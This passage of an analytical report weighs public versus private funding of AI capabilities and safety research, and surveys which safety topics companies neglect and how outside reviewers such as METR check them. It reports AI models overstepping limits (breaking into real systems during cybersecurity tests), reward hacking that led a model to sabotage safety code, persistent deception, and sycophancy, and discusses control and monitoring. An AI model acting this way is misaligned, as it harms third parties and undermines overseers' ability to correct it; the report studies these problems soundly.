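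| Money for AI | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Private investment in US AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion |
| Private investment in US AI companies, 2024 | About $110 billion |
| Federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements, 2024 | $5.9 billion |
| Federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements, 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion |
| Expected capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion |

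The private figure for 2024 is calculated from the 160% growth that Stanford HAI reports for 2025. In 2024, the fairest year for comparison, private investors put in about 19 times as much as the federal government. The last row is Fitzgerald's (2026) total of company forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX*. It is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

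None of these figures measures only capabilities research. A company can spend its investors' money on advertising or on running chatbots for customers, and capital spending covers things like buildings and chips. The health department provided 42% of federal AI grant money in 2024, and much of that probably paid for using AI in medicine. The NSF provided 38%, or about $1.9 billion. Even if only a tenth of private investment in 2025 went to capabilities research, it would be about 15 times the NSF's AI grants.

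Other governments are harder to compare. Stanford HAI counts $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in Europe from 2013 to 2024, but this total excludes grants and often uses a contract's maximum value. China's state investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, so private money does not dominate to the same extent everywhere.

### Models and computing power

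Epoch AI listed 95 notable models for 2025. Stanford HAI reports that companies built 87 of them alone and 5 with universities, while universities built 1 alone. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, using criteria such as record performance and citations, so the list may omit a promising new design that nobody has scaled up yet. Even so, companies have overtaken universities, which produced the most notable models each year until 2014, according to *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024).

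Cost explains much of it. Google spent less than $1,000 on computing for its first transformer in 2017 and almost $200 million for Gemini Ultra in 2023. Klyman and colleagues also collected announcements about the H100, then Nvidia's best chip for AI.

| Owner | H100 chips bought, ordered or in use, 2023–2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Princeton University | 300 |
| Harvard University | 384 |
| University of Texas at Austin | 600 |
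| xAI (one cluster) | 100,000 |
| Meta | 350,000 |

Both groups have had time to buy more chips since then, but Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. At that rate, a university that buys no new chips loses about 70% of its share every year.

Public money is worth spending on chips for universities if there is valuable research that needs them and that companies will not do. Universities' lack of chips does not by itself justify the spending. Universities cannot build airliners either, and few people think governments should buy them aircraft factories.

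### What companies may neglect

The most plausible gap in corporate funding is research on methods other than the main family, large transformers trained on huge amounts of data. In the studies of research diversity, companies' papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers did, and a company that sells access to a transformer gains most from improving it.

*Securing America's Future in AI* (Gill, 2025) summarizes the view of a group of American computing researchers that companies mostly improve products while universities look five to ten years ahead. This contrast is too simple, since the transformer came from a company, but it fits theoretical research better. A mathematical explanation of why large networks work well on examples they have never seen could help every AI developer, but the company that paid for it would have little to sell.

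Small, cheap systems are a weaker example. OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer adjustable connections than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several tests. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Such systems are useful to people who cannot afford large models, but companies also have a powerful reason to cut costs, since a 10% saving on the four largest companies' capital spending would be worth over $70 billion a year. Gill cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model cheaply, as evidence that researchers can innovate without massive resources, but it is equally good evidence that companies will look for cheaper methods without public help.

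Companies may also neglect people who cannot pay much. Suppose an AI tool would spare a million people in a poor country a week of illness, but they could afford only $2 each. A company would earn at most $2 million, however much the week of health mattered to those people. This is a good reason for public funding, but it differs from Nelson and Arrow's, because the company might not find the work worthwhile even if it captured everything its customers could pay. The case depends on giving poor people's needs more weight than the market does, and it often supports paying for new uses of existing AI instead of more capable models.

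### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a field can become stuck with one research idea because that idea suits the available hardware and software, even if another is better.

Graphics chips multiply large grids of numbers quickly, which is most of what a transformer does. Researchers whose ideas fit these chips get results sooner, and companies build products on those results. Chipmakers then design the next generation of chips for the methods customers already use, which puts other methods further behind.

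Suppose method A uses 90% of a chip's potential speed and method B uses only 3%, because its calculations don't fit the chip well. B needs only a tenth as many calculations, but it still takes three times as long to run. A researcher comparing the two would reasonably choose A, and nobody would have much reason to build a chip for B.

Researchers knew how to train neural networks decades before they had fast enough machines. Hooker describes a 2012 experiment in which Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to teach a network to recognize cats, among other things. A year later, another team did comparable work with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. She also cites capsule networks, a more recent design from Hinton's group that ran poorly on the chips of the time.

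The market alone may not correct this. A better method might need new chips and software before anyone could show that it was better, and a company that paid for both might then see its rivals copy the method. The largest companies also have hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment that a different method could make less valuable. They are in a similar position to Arrow's monopolist, who gains less from an invention because it replaces existing profits.

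But the argument doesn't show which neglected method deserves support, or that any would beat transformers. Most unpopular ideas are probably unpopular for good reasons. Governments have also backed the wrong hardware, as Japan did in the 1980s with computers built for logic programming. A sensible public program would therefore put a little money into each of several designs, including some that need unusual chips, and expect most to fail.

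### Public computing schemes

The main American response to the computing gap is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers and teachers access to chips, data and models from public agencies and companies. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the NSF is making the program permanent, GovExec (2026) reports. A bipartisan group of senators has also reintroduced a bill to establish it in law, according to MeriTalk.

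The program is small. The task force that planned it estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. At this year's rate, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on equipment and buildings in less than two days.

The NSF's new award provides $35 million over five years to run the program. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will use it to build a single website for users, coordinate the organizations that supply computing power, and train researchers (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award does not pay for research or new equipment, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate $100 million NSF program, announced in August 2026, will support regional computing hubs.

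Switzerland has gone further for its size. Klyman and colleagues report that its national supercomputing center offers academics more than 10,000 H100s, over 30 times as many as Princeton bought. Swiss researchers used the center to train Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025. Still, 10,000 chips are only about 0.06% of the world's total.

The number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Much of the growth came from EuroHPC, a partnership through which European governments buy supercomputers together. North America had 41 and China 85. These counts are a poor measure of total computing power, because one large machine can outperform dozens of small ones.

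Public computing schemes let more people do AI research, but they do little about the hardware lottery. If a government buys the same chips as Meta, the researchers who use them will find the same methods easiest to use. A program meant to explore alternatives would also need to pay for unusual chips and for engineers to write the software that makes them usable.

### The case against more public money

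The best argument against subsidizing general capabilities research is that the largest companies already have enough reason to pay for it. Suppose a $10 million project would find a way to make training 5% cheaper. A company that spends $1 billion a year on training would save $50 million a year, so it should do the project even if every rival copies the result. Similarly, General Electric sold so many lamps that it could profit from basic research on them.

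Companies usually capture only a small share of the value of new technology. Stanford HAI cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators have historically kept about 3%. It also reports a survey that asked Americans how much they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. The answers implied that users get $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay, far more than the companies' American revenue.

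These figures support the first premise of the case for public funding, but, as Trajtenberg warned, an average doesn't show what the next project would add. A company that expects to keep only 3% of a project's value will still pay for it if the project is worth more than 33 times its cost. The scale of private investment suggests that investors expect either enormous benefits or a share much larger than 3%.

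Secrecy lets companies capture a larger share of the benefits of their research, which reduces the need for a subsidy. In 2025, companies and other developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code.

Public research can also benefit large companies most. If a university published the method behind the 5% saving in training costs, the company would save $50 million a year, while a university laboratory that spent $100,000 on training would save $5,000. Competition might lead the company to pass some of its savings on to customers, so the public money would not necessarily be wasted. But taxpayers would have paid for research that the company had good reason to fund itself.

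Companies may also find the best alternative methods. Investors funded 1,953 new American AI companies in 2025, and start-ups have no old equipment to protect. Hyperdimensional reported in early 2024 that the leading laboratories had already tried most of the ideas academics were testing, often on a larger scale. This claim is secondhand, and it is hard to check because the laboratories do not publish their failures. If it is true, much public research on mainstream methods duplicates work companies have already done.

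The argument against public funding is weaker for theory and for designs that do not suit current chips. Neural networks survived their unpopular years mainly on public and charitable money, and nothing guarantees that investors would support the next such idea for twenty years. That justifies a modest program for unpopular research, but not an attempt to match the companies' spending, which some advocates seem to want. Klyman and colleagues, for example, note that even a proposed $32 billion a year of federal spending would be less than a tenth of industry investment, and call for more ambitious funding. They work at a university institute that could benefit from it.

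### When faster progress harms other people

The original test of whether a firm does too little research compared a project's cost, C, with its value to society, V, and with the part of that value the firm captures, aV. It assumed that the research would harm no one outside the firm. This is usually reasonable for a better light bulb, but AI capabilities can harm people who had no say in the decision to develop them.

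Some of these harms are easy to measure. Stanford HAI estimates that training Grok 4 released greenhouse gases equivalent to 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide. Assuming each ton does $200 of damage, the total is about $15 million. Other harms are much harder to estimate. A method that makes models better at finding flaws in software helps criminals as well as the people who fix those flaws. One company's advance may also push its rivals to release new models before testing them properly.

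Let H be the expected harm to people outside the firm. Society now gains only if V − H is greater than C. A firm that pays for none of the harm still goes ahead whenever aV is greater than C. The four invented projects below each cost $10 million.

| Invented project | V | a | H | Firm's gain (aV − C) | Society's gain (V − H − C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of how networks learn | $100 million | 5% | $5 million | −$5 million | +$85 million |
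| Better translation for travelers | $60 million | 30% | $5 million | +$8 million | +$45 million |
| More capable general model | $100 million | 20% | $120 million | +$10 million | −$30 million |
| General training method | $100 million | 5% | $120 million | −$5 million | −$30 million |

Public money would help with the theory, which is worth doing but unprofitable. It would add nothing to the translation project, since the firm will do that anyway. The firm also builds the more capable model, although society would be better off without it. A grant for the training method would leave society $30 million worse off once H is included. Leaving out H, as the usual argument does, makes the method look like a $90 million gain that the market has missed and an ideal candidate for a grant.

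Firms do pay for some of the harm they cause, through lawsuits or lost customers. If b is the share they pay, a firm invests when aV − bH is greater than C. The difference between society's gain and the firm's is then:

(1 − a)V − (1 − b)H

Firms undervalue a project when the benefits they ignore exceed the harms they ignore, and overvalue it when the harms are larger. So someone who wants to subsidize capabilities research has to show that the ignored benefits exceed the ignored harms, not just that companies capture only 3% of the benefits of AI.

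If stricter liability law made firms pay for all the harm they caused, b would equal 1 and the second part of the formula would disappear. Firms would then do too little research again, and the usual case for public funding would return, at least for projects whose benefits exceed their harms. In practice, a company can pay only what it can afford, so liability cannot fully cover the worst disasters.

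Competition can lead to too much research even if H is zero. If a slightly better model lets a company take $1 billion of sales from a rival, the company counts the whole amount as a gain, even though the rival's loss cancels out most of it and customers may gain only a little.

#### How large H might be

Nobody knows how large H is for most capabilities research. If a new method raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, it adds $100 million to H. An increase of one in a million would add only $1 million. No experiment can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, but the difference would decide whether the training method in the table was worth funding.

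H can also be negative. Better AI may help programmers fix software before criminals attack it, and faster medical research could prevent deaths. People who expect large benefits like these and little danger can accept the formula and still favor subsidies. The disagreement is therefore about risk, and evidence on research spending cannot resolve it.

A government may not count H correctly either. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that national security and competition with China shape the Genesis Mission more than scientific priorities do. A government that fears falling behind has much the same reason as a company to ignore risks to others, especially people abroad, so public funding can speed up a race as well as fill gaps in private funding.

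### Understanding and scrutiny

Supporters of public research can reply that open work also lowers H, because outsiders need to understand AI systems to find their faults. Stanford HAI warns that missing training code makes it harder to reproduce companies' results and check their safety claims. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that governments that don't help build a technology's foundations lose sight of where it is going.

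This reply becomes stronger if leading companies have already tried most academic ideas in secret. A university that rediscovers one of their methods adds little to what the most capable models can do, but it lets everyone else learn how those models work. Publishing the method might still help weaker companies or criminals catch up, so openness can raise H as well as lower it.

The reply supports some projects much better than others. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five that used public computing power. One helps farmers identify pests, another plans cancer treatment, and a third tests how well AI can untie knots in a simulation. The other two come closer to scrutinizing AI itself. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and a project at Northeastern University lets scientists examine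 the internal calculations of large language models. Neither project requires making the most advanced models more capable.

Governments can also get some of this information without paying for capabilities research. Kim points out that they regulated genetically modified crops without running competing research programs, by requiring developers to show that their products were safe. They could similarly require AI companies to disclose how they train and test their models.

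Disclosure can't replace every experiment, however. To learn how a change in training data affects a model's behavior, someone has to train the model more than once. A public laboratory could do this with models well behind the best commercial ones and publish the data and code. That would give outsiders much of the understanding they need while adding little to the most advanced capabilities. Some behavior may appear only in larger models, though.

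## Which safety questions companies leave unstudied

Safety research aims to reduce the harm AI does, so the main objection to subsidizing capabilities research mostly does not apply to it. But AI companies already do a lot of safety research for their own reasons, so a government could still waste money by paying for work they would do anyway. A company loses business if its chatbot insults customers, so it has reason to study how to prevent that. It has little reason to study how its AI agents might cause an accident by interacting with a rival's, since nobody may be able to tell whose fault the accident was. A funder therefore needs to know what companies will study without public money.

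### Who gains from a safety result

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, consider three reasons why a company might do safety research: it can improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. These gains have a total value of G to the company, which also avoids its share, b, of any harm the research prevents. If a project costs C and prevents expected harm of D, the company goes ahead when G + bD is greater than C. Society benefits from all of the harm prevented, so the project is worth doing whenever D alone is greater than C.

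The three invented projects below each cost $10 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm.

| Invented project | G | b | Company's return (G + bD) | Does the company invest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training that makes a chatbot more helpful and less offensive | $50 million | 5% | $55 million | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, required by law | $7 million | 5% | $12 million | Yes |
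| Study of accidents between different companies' AI agents | $1 million | 1% | $2 million | No |

All three prevent the same amount of harm, but the company pays for only two of them. If the government repealed the law and G for the tests fell to $2 million, the company would drop the tests too. Regulation can therefore close some gaps in safety research without public money.

Real projects are harder to price but can be roughly sorted the same way. The middle column of the table below mostly follows Delaney and colleagues, and the last column is a looser judgment. A misaligned model is one inclined to act in ways its developer does not want.

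| Safety research | What the company gains | What others gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on human feedback | A more useful product and fewer offensive replies | Better-behaved models from other companies, once the method is public |
| Robustness to strange or hostile inputs | Customers in fields where failures are costly, such as surgery | Protection from people who try to misuse the model |
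| Tests for dangerous abilities | Compliance with the law and support for claims of safety | Early warning, if the tests are strict |
| Interpretability | Easier recruiting and perhaps better designs | A way to check other developers' models |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | Little, and perhaps bad publicity | Evidence about which safety methods work |
| Safety among interacting AI systems | Some, but blame for failures is hard to assign | Fewer accidents in shared systems such as roads and markets |
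| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | Little for years | Possibly a great deal, if one of them works |

A company may also study a question in a way that serves its own interests better than the public's. Tests for dangerous abilities are the obvious example. Companies want tests that satisfy regulators, but a strict test might stop them from selling a model. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and charities support work on such tests regardless of how much companies do. Hiring outside testers only partly solves the problem, because a company can choose the testers whose tests are easiest to pass.

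### How human feedback became a product feature

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. If someone asks it how to fix a leaking tap, it may reply with more questions about taps, because a web page might continue that way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a way to correct this. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and gives each new answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

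Researchers first developed this method for safety, but it also made chatbots easier to sell by making them respond to what users were asking for. It protected companies' reputations too, by reducing offensive replies. Few kinds of safety research have benefited companies so much, and a company that sells chatbots hardly needs a grant to work on this method.

But the method has a weakness that matters more as models improve. It depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. A rater can judge a recipe, but may not notice a subtle flaw in 10,000 lines of computer code. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and they have proposed several solutions:

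- AI feedback, in which a model judges answers against a set of written principles. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" is an example.
- Debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and criticize each other's reasoning, and a person decides who won.
- Amplification, in which a person works with many copies of a trusted model. Developers train a stronger model to imitate the whole team, then repeat the process with the stronger model.

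AI feedback is already useful in products, while debate and amplification were still speculative in 2024. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that would be useful soon. So even in the most popular area of company safety research, some of the questions that matter most for future models may need outside support.

Commercial pressure can also make a safety method worse. If raters and customers enjoy agreement, a company that trains its chatbot on their feedback may end up rewarding flattery. Chatbots often claim to share their users' opinions, and they can be more likely to repeat a common misconception to someone who seems less educated. The company has some reason to fix this, since customers also want correct answers, but it has more reason to stop its chatbot from insulting people.

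### What companies published up to 2024

To find out which topics companies were working on, Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted each paper into the category that fit it best, then used their analysis of incentives to forecast what would happen over the next few years.

| Topic | Papers | Forecast for company research |
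| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | No large fall |
| Safety tests | 9 (11%) | No large fall |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 (3%) | Some growth |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Some growth |
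| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 (3%) | Continued neglect |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 (1%) | Continued neglect |
| Safety among interacting AI systems | 0 | Continued neglect |

The counts are a rough guide to what companies were doing. They leave out unpublished work, which may be common in robustness because a paper on stopping an attack can help attackers. They also leave out most papers whose first author worked elsewhere. Google DeepMind had a team studying how AI systems interact and had published a set of tests for cooperation among them, but none of that work met the inclusion criteria.

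Anthropic wrote most of the industry's papers on interpretability, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than any incentive that all companies share. If so, a change of management at Anthropic could end much of the industry's published work on the subject.

The three topics in the last rows had different problems. Researchers deliberately build misaligned models to test ideas on something simpler or safer than the real subject, much as biologists study mice. In one experiment, models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. A company might avoid such work because it could alarm the public or encourage regulation. It could also create legal trouble, since a company that knew how its product might fail is more likely to lose a negligence case.

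When AI systems cause harm by interacting, it can be hard to decide who is to blame. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions among trading programs helped to briefly wipe out roughly a trillion dollars in stock market value, though none of the programs' owners intended it. Companies that wanted to study such failures together might also worry about antitrust law.

Developers test models for dangerous behavior and are somewhat reassured when they find none, but a test can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations in which a model will be used. Some researchers would prefer a system that is safe by design, with a mathematical proof that its risk is below a set level. Nobody knows how to prove this for today's large neural networks. A company that tried to build such a system would have to invest in an unproven alternative, and the first safe systems might be less capable than the ones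 it already sells.

### How the forecast has held up

The forecast about deliberately misaligned models was wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked other teams to discover it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), OpenAI researchers trained models to give bad advice on narrow subjects such as health, found that the models then misbehaved much more widely, and identified internal patterns linked to the change. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including trying to sabotage code for safety research.

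Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue this work against its commercial interests, so OpenAI's paper is better evidence that they misjudged the incentives. They seem to have underestimated how useful misaligned models would become to the companies. A developer needs some of these models to show that its safety tests would catch one. In its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic argues that its own models are unlikely to be severely misaligned, partly because of experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", which probably means work of this kind.

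The forecast about interacting systems was partly right. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) argues that a group of AI agents might together reach abilities that no single agent has, and proposes that agents deal with each other in controlled markets with records that people can audit. The forecast expected companies to neglect this topic, but the paper is a proposal and not an experiment. Companies also now sell teams of agents that work together. When all the agents belong to one company, customers know whom to blame, so the company has a good reason to study how they fail. Accidents between different companies' agents are still harder to blame on one company, so each company has less reason to study them.

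The forecast has been most accurate about systems that are safe by design. The closest exception is *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. It addresses attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The researchers put a protective layer around an ordinary language model so that outside text cannot change which steps the agent takes. This provides guarantees about one kind of attack, but the model itself is as hard to understand as before. The system is very different from the new kinds of AI that the forecast was about.

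A topic that companies neglect may still be a poor investment for others. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out how promising each approach was. They mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a leading supporter of mathematical work on the foundations of safe AI, had moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting results in time. The British government, meanwhile, was putting £59 million into AI with mathematical guarantees.

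The forecast also included some growth in research on control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned. For example, a weaker but trusted model might check a stronger model's code for hidden flaws. There were no company papers on control in the 2024 count. Two years later, Anthropic's risk report covered monitoring of its models' work inside the company, software that blocks dangerous actions, and sandboxes that limit what a model can reach. Anthropic now uses its models heavily in its own research, so it would be among the first harmed by a misaligned one.

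A few papers can show that companies have started studying a topic, but not what share of their research it receives. Still, one clear failure out of three within about a year is a good reason not to base a long funding program on a 2024 list of neglected topics.

### Research on AI in everyday use

Delaney and colleagues considered only research on making AI systems safe to build, which leaves out most of what happens once people use them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at research on both building and use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability, with the help of an OpenAI model.

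By this count, companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did (about 15% compared with about 12%, calculated from the published totals). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

Company researchers increasingly studied models before release, through training methods and laboratory tests. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes topics that matter once a product is in use, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, copyright violations and false answers. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of them, compared with 6% of university papers.

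Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives. A company that publishes evidence that its chatbot misleads patients may lose customers and end up in court. This is plausible, but it can't explain why universities, which have no chatbot sales to protect, published little more on these topics than companies did. If fear of bad publicity were the whole problem, universities should have published several times as much.

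The two percentages are approximate, because a keyword search will miss papers that use other words and include some that mention a topic only in passing. The six universities were chosen for their strength in AI, and researchers elsewhere may do more of the work on medicine or misinformation. But a gap of two percentage points gives little support to the idea that universities automatically study whatever companies ignore.

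Strauss and colleagues found that only academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias, the study of unjustified differences in how models treat people. Bias is relatively easy to study from outside the company. A researcher can send a chatbot a thousand job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the replies. Many of the other neglected topics require information that only the company has.

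### What outsiders cannot see

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether chatbots make lonely teenagers more isolated. Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, faces lawsuits accusing it of designing addictive products and encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. The lawsuits describe individual cases but can't show how common such cases are. Twenty cases among 20,000 heavy users would be one in a thousand, but twenty among 20 million would be one in a million, which might be no higher than among teenagers who never use a chatbot. Unlike the psychologist, the company knows how many heavy users it has and could follow how their conversations change over months.

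Strauss and colleagues list four kinds of information that companies mostly keep to themselves: records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behavior, and the results of internal tests. Outsiders have to rely on incomplete databases of incidents, collections of conversations that are old or too heavily summarized, and their own tests of public models. These tests can show how a model answers a question about suicide, but not how often people ask such questions or what they do afterwards.

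Even AI companies have an incomplete view of how people use their models. Many people use a model through another business's app, which may lack the protections built into the developer's own chatbot. Researchers have published very little on how well those businesses protect their users. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy, but at the time of the study it covered only people using Anthropic's own app.

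Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers organized access to usage data, with some legal protection for companies whose data reveals a problem. Without that protection, people who sue a company may be able to use the records it shared as evidence. Privacy is a harder obstacle. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, often in enough detail for a stranger to identify them. Researchers could work with the data on the company's computers and take away only statistics, but someone would still have to decide who gets access and what they may publish.

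Access matters more than money for some of these questions. A government could give the psychologist $5 million without making the study possible. Chesterman and Loy argue that universities should stop trying to compete with companies at the frontier and instead judge whether AI research is reliable and act as a check on private interests. That division of work seems sensible, but it won't achieve much if companies decide which products and records academics can examine.

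### What companies do better

Only companies are in a position to research some safety questions. They have their models months before anyone else sees them, and they know how they trained each one. They can also use their best models to help with the research.

Companies also have direct reasons to prevent failures. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to the company's practices. The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

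A university could not have come close to matching Anthropic's search for similar incidents. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models had done in tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found no other incidents as serious as the ones already known.

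By then, however, there were four known incidents. Anthropic's original search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. It contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic might eventually have found the break-in without preparing for an outside review, but it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

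Companies also publish some unflattering findings voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other disclosures, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left these out. But outsiders learn about such problems only if the company notices and chooses to publish them.

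### METR's October review

METR's review of the same risk report shows what outsiders can add even with limited access. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

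The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This matters because good safeguards might also work on the next model, whereas limited ability offers less protection with each new one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

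They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, which led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Still, reviewers who work from a company's own document can find a weak argument more easily than a missing fact. The transcripts that Anthropic overlooked in July, for example, would not have appeared in any report that METR reviewed. In an Anthropic experiment, four teams tried to discover the hidden aim of a misaligned model. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. One experiment with four teams is not much evidence, but it suggests that outside reviewers need to be able to do more than talk to the model.

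### Access, redaction and independence

METR has since gained much more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as colleagues. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

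Two METR publications from November show that fuller access is valuable and that its findings are difficult to report. Both used extensive private data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models had been low in July. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a disagreement the public would want to know about.

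METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the reasons for METR's conclusions. For this work Anthropic could remove any private information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said it made the cuts to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a commercial motive, but withholding the information may also be in the public interest if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. METR was at least free to publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing.

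In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that the whole arrangement is inadequate. Gyges objects to Anthropic's comparison between METR and the government supervisors who work inside large banks, because those supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can send METR's staff home whenever it likes. METR has only about 35 employees. It takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money, and some of its staff have close social ties to people at the companies.

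The objection about power is hard to answer, because METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic delay a model. The evidence gives less support to the suspicion that METR will go easy on the company. Its reviewers had criticized Anthropic before the new arrangement, both in October and in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In that review, which covered the February report, they wrote that they did not think it "adequately supports its conclusion". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterward. But reviewers who now depend on the company's goodwill for access could become more cautious, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

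A public body can avoid some of these problems, though it still needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased or unprotected model. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with its usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute published the results on August 4. Anthropic's own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed in October, alongside an independent report. Outside testing can also cause harm, as it did here. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, its normal practice at the time, and has since stopped doing so.

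Google, Meta and OpenAI have also allowed outside assessment, through a pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger that AI agents used inside these companies might escape control. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, points out that reviewers need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Few people with the skills to assess a frontier model have no wish to work for the company that built it.

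So far, this kind of access has mostly gone to people who study catastrophic risks. That makes sense given the stakes, but it does little for research on how chatbots affect their users. Anthropic can require METR to leave customer data out of its reports. A psychologist who wants to study lonely teenagers would need a separate agreement with the companies, which have more to lose from the findings.

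## Who pays for safety research, and how to choose what to fund

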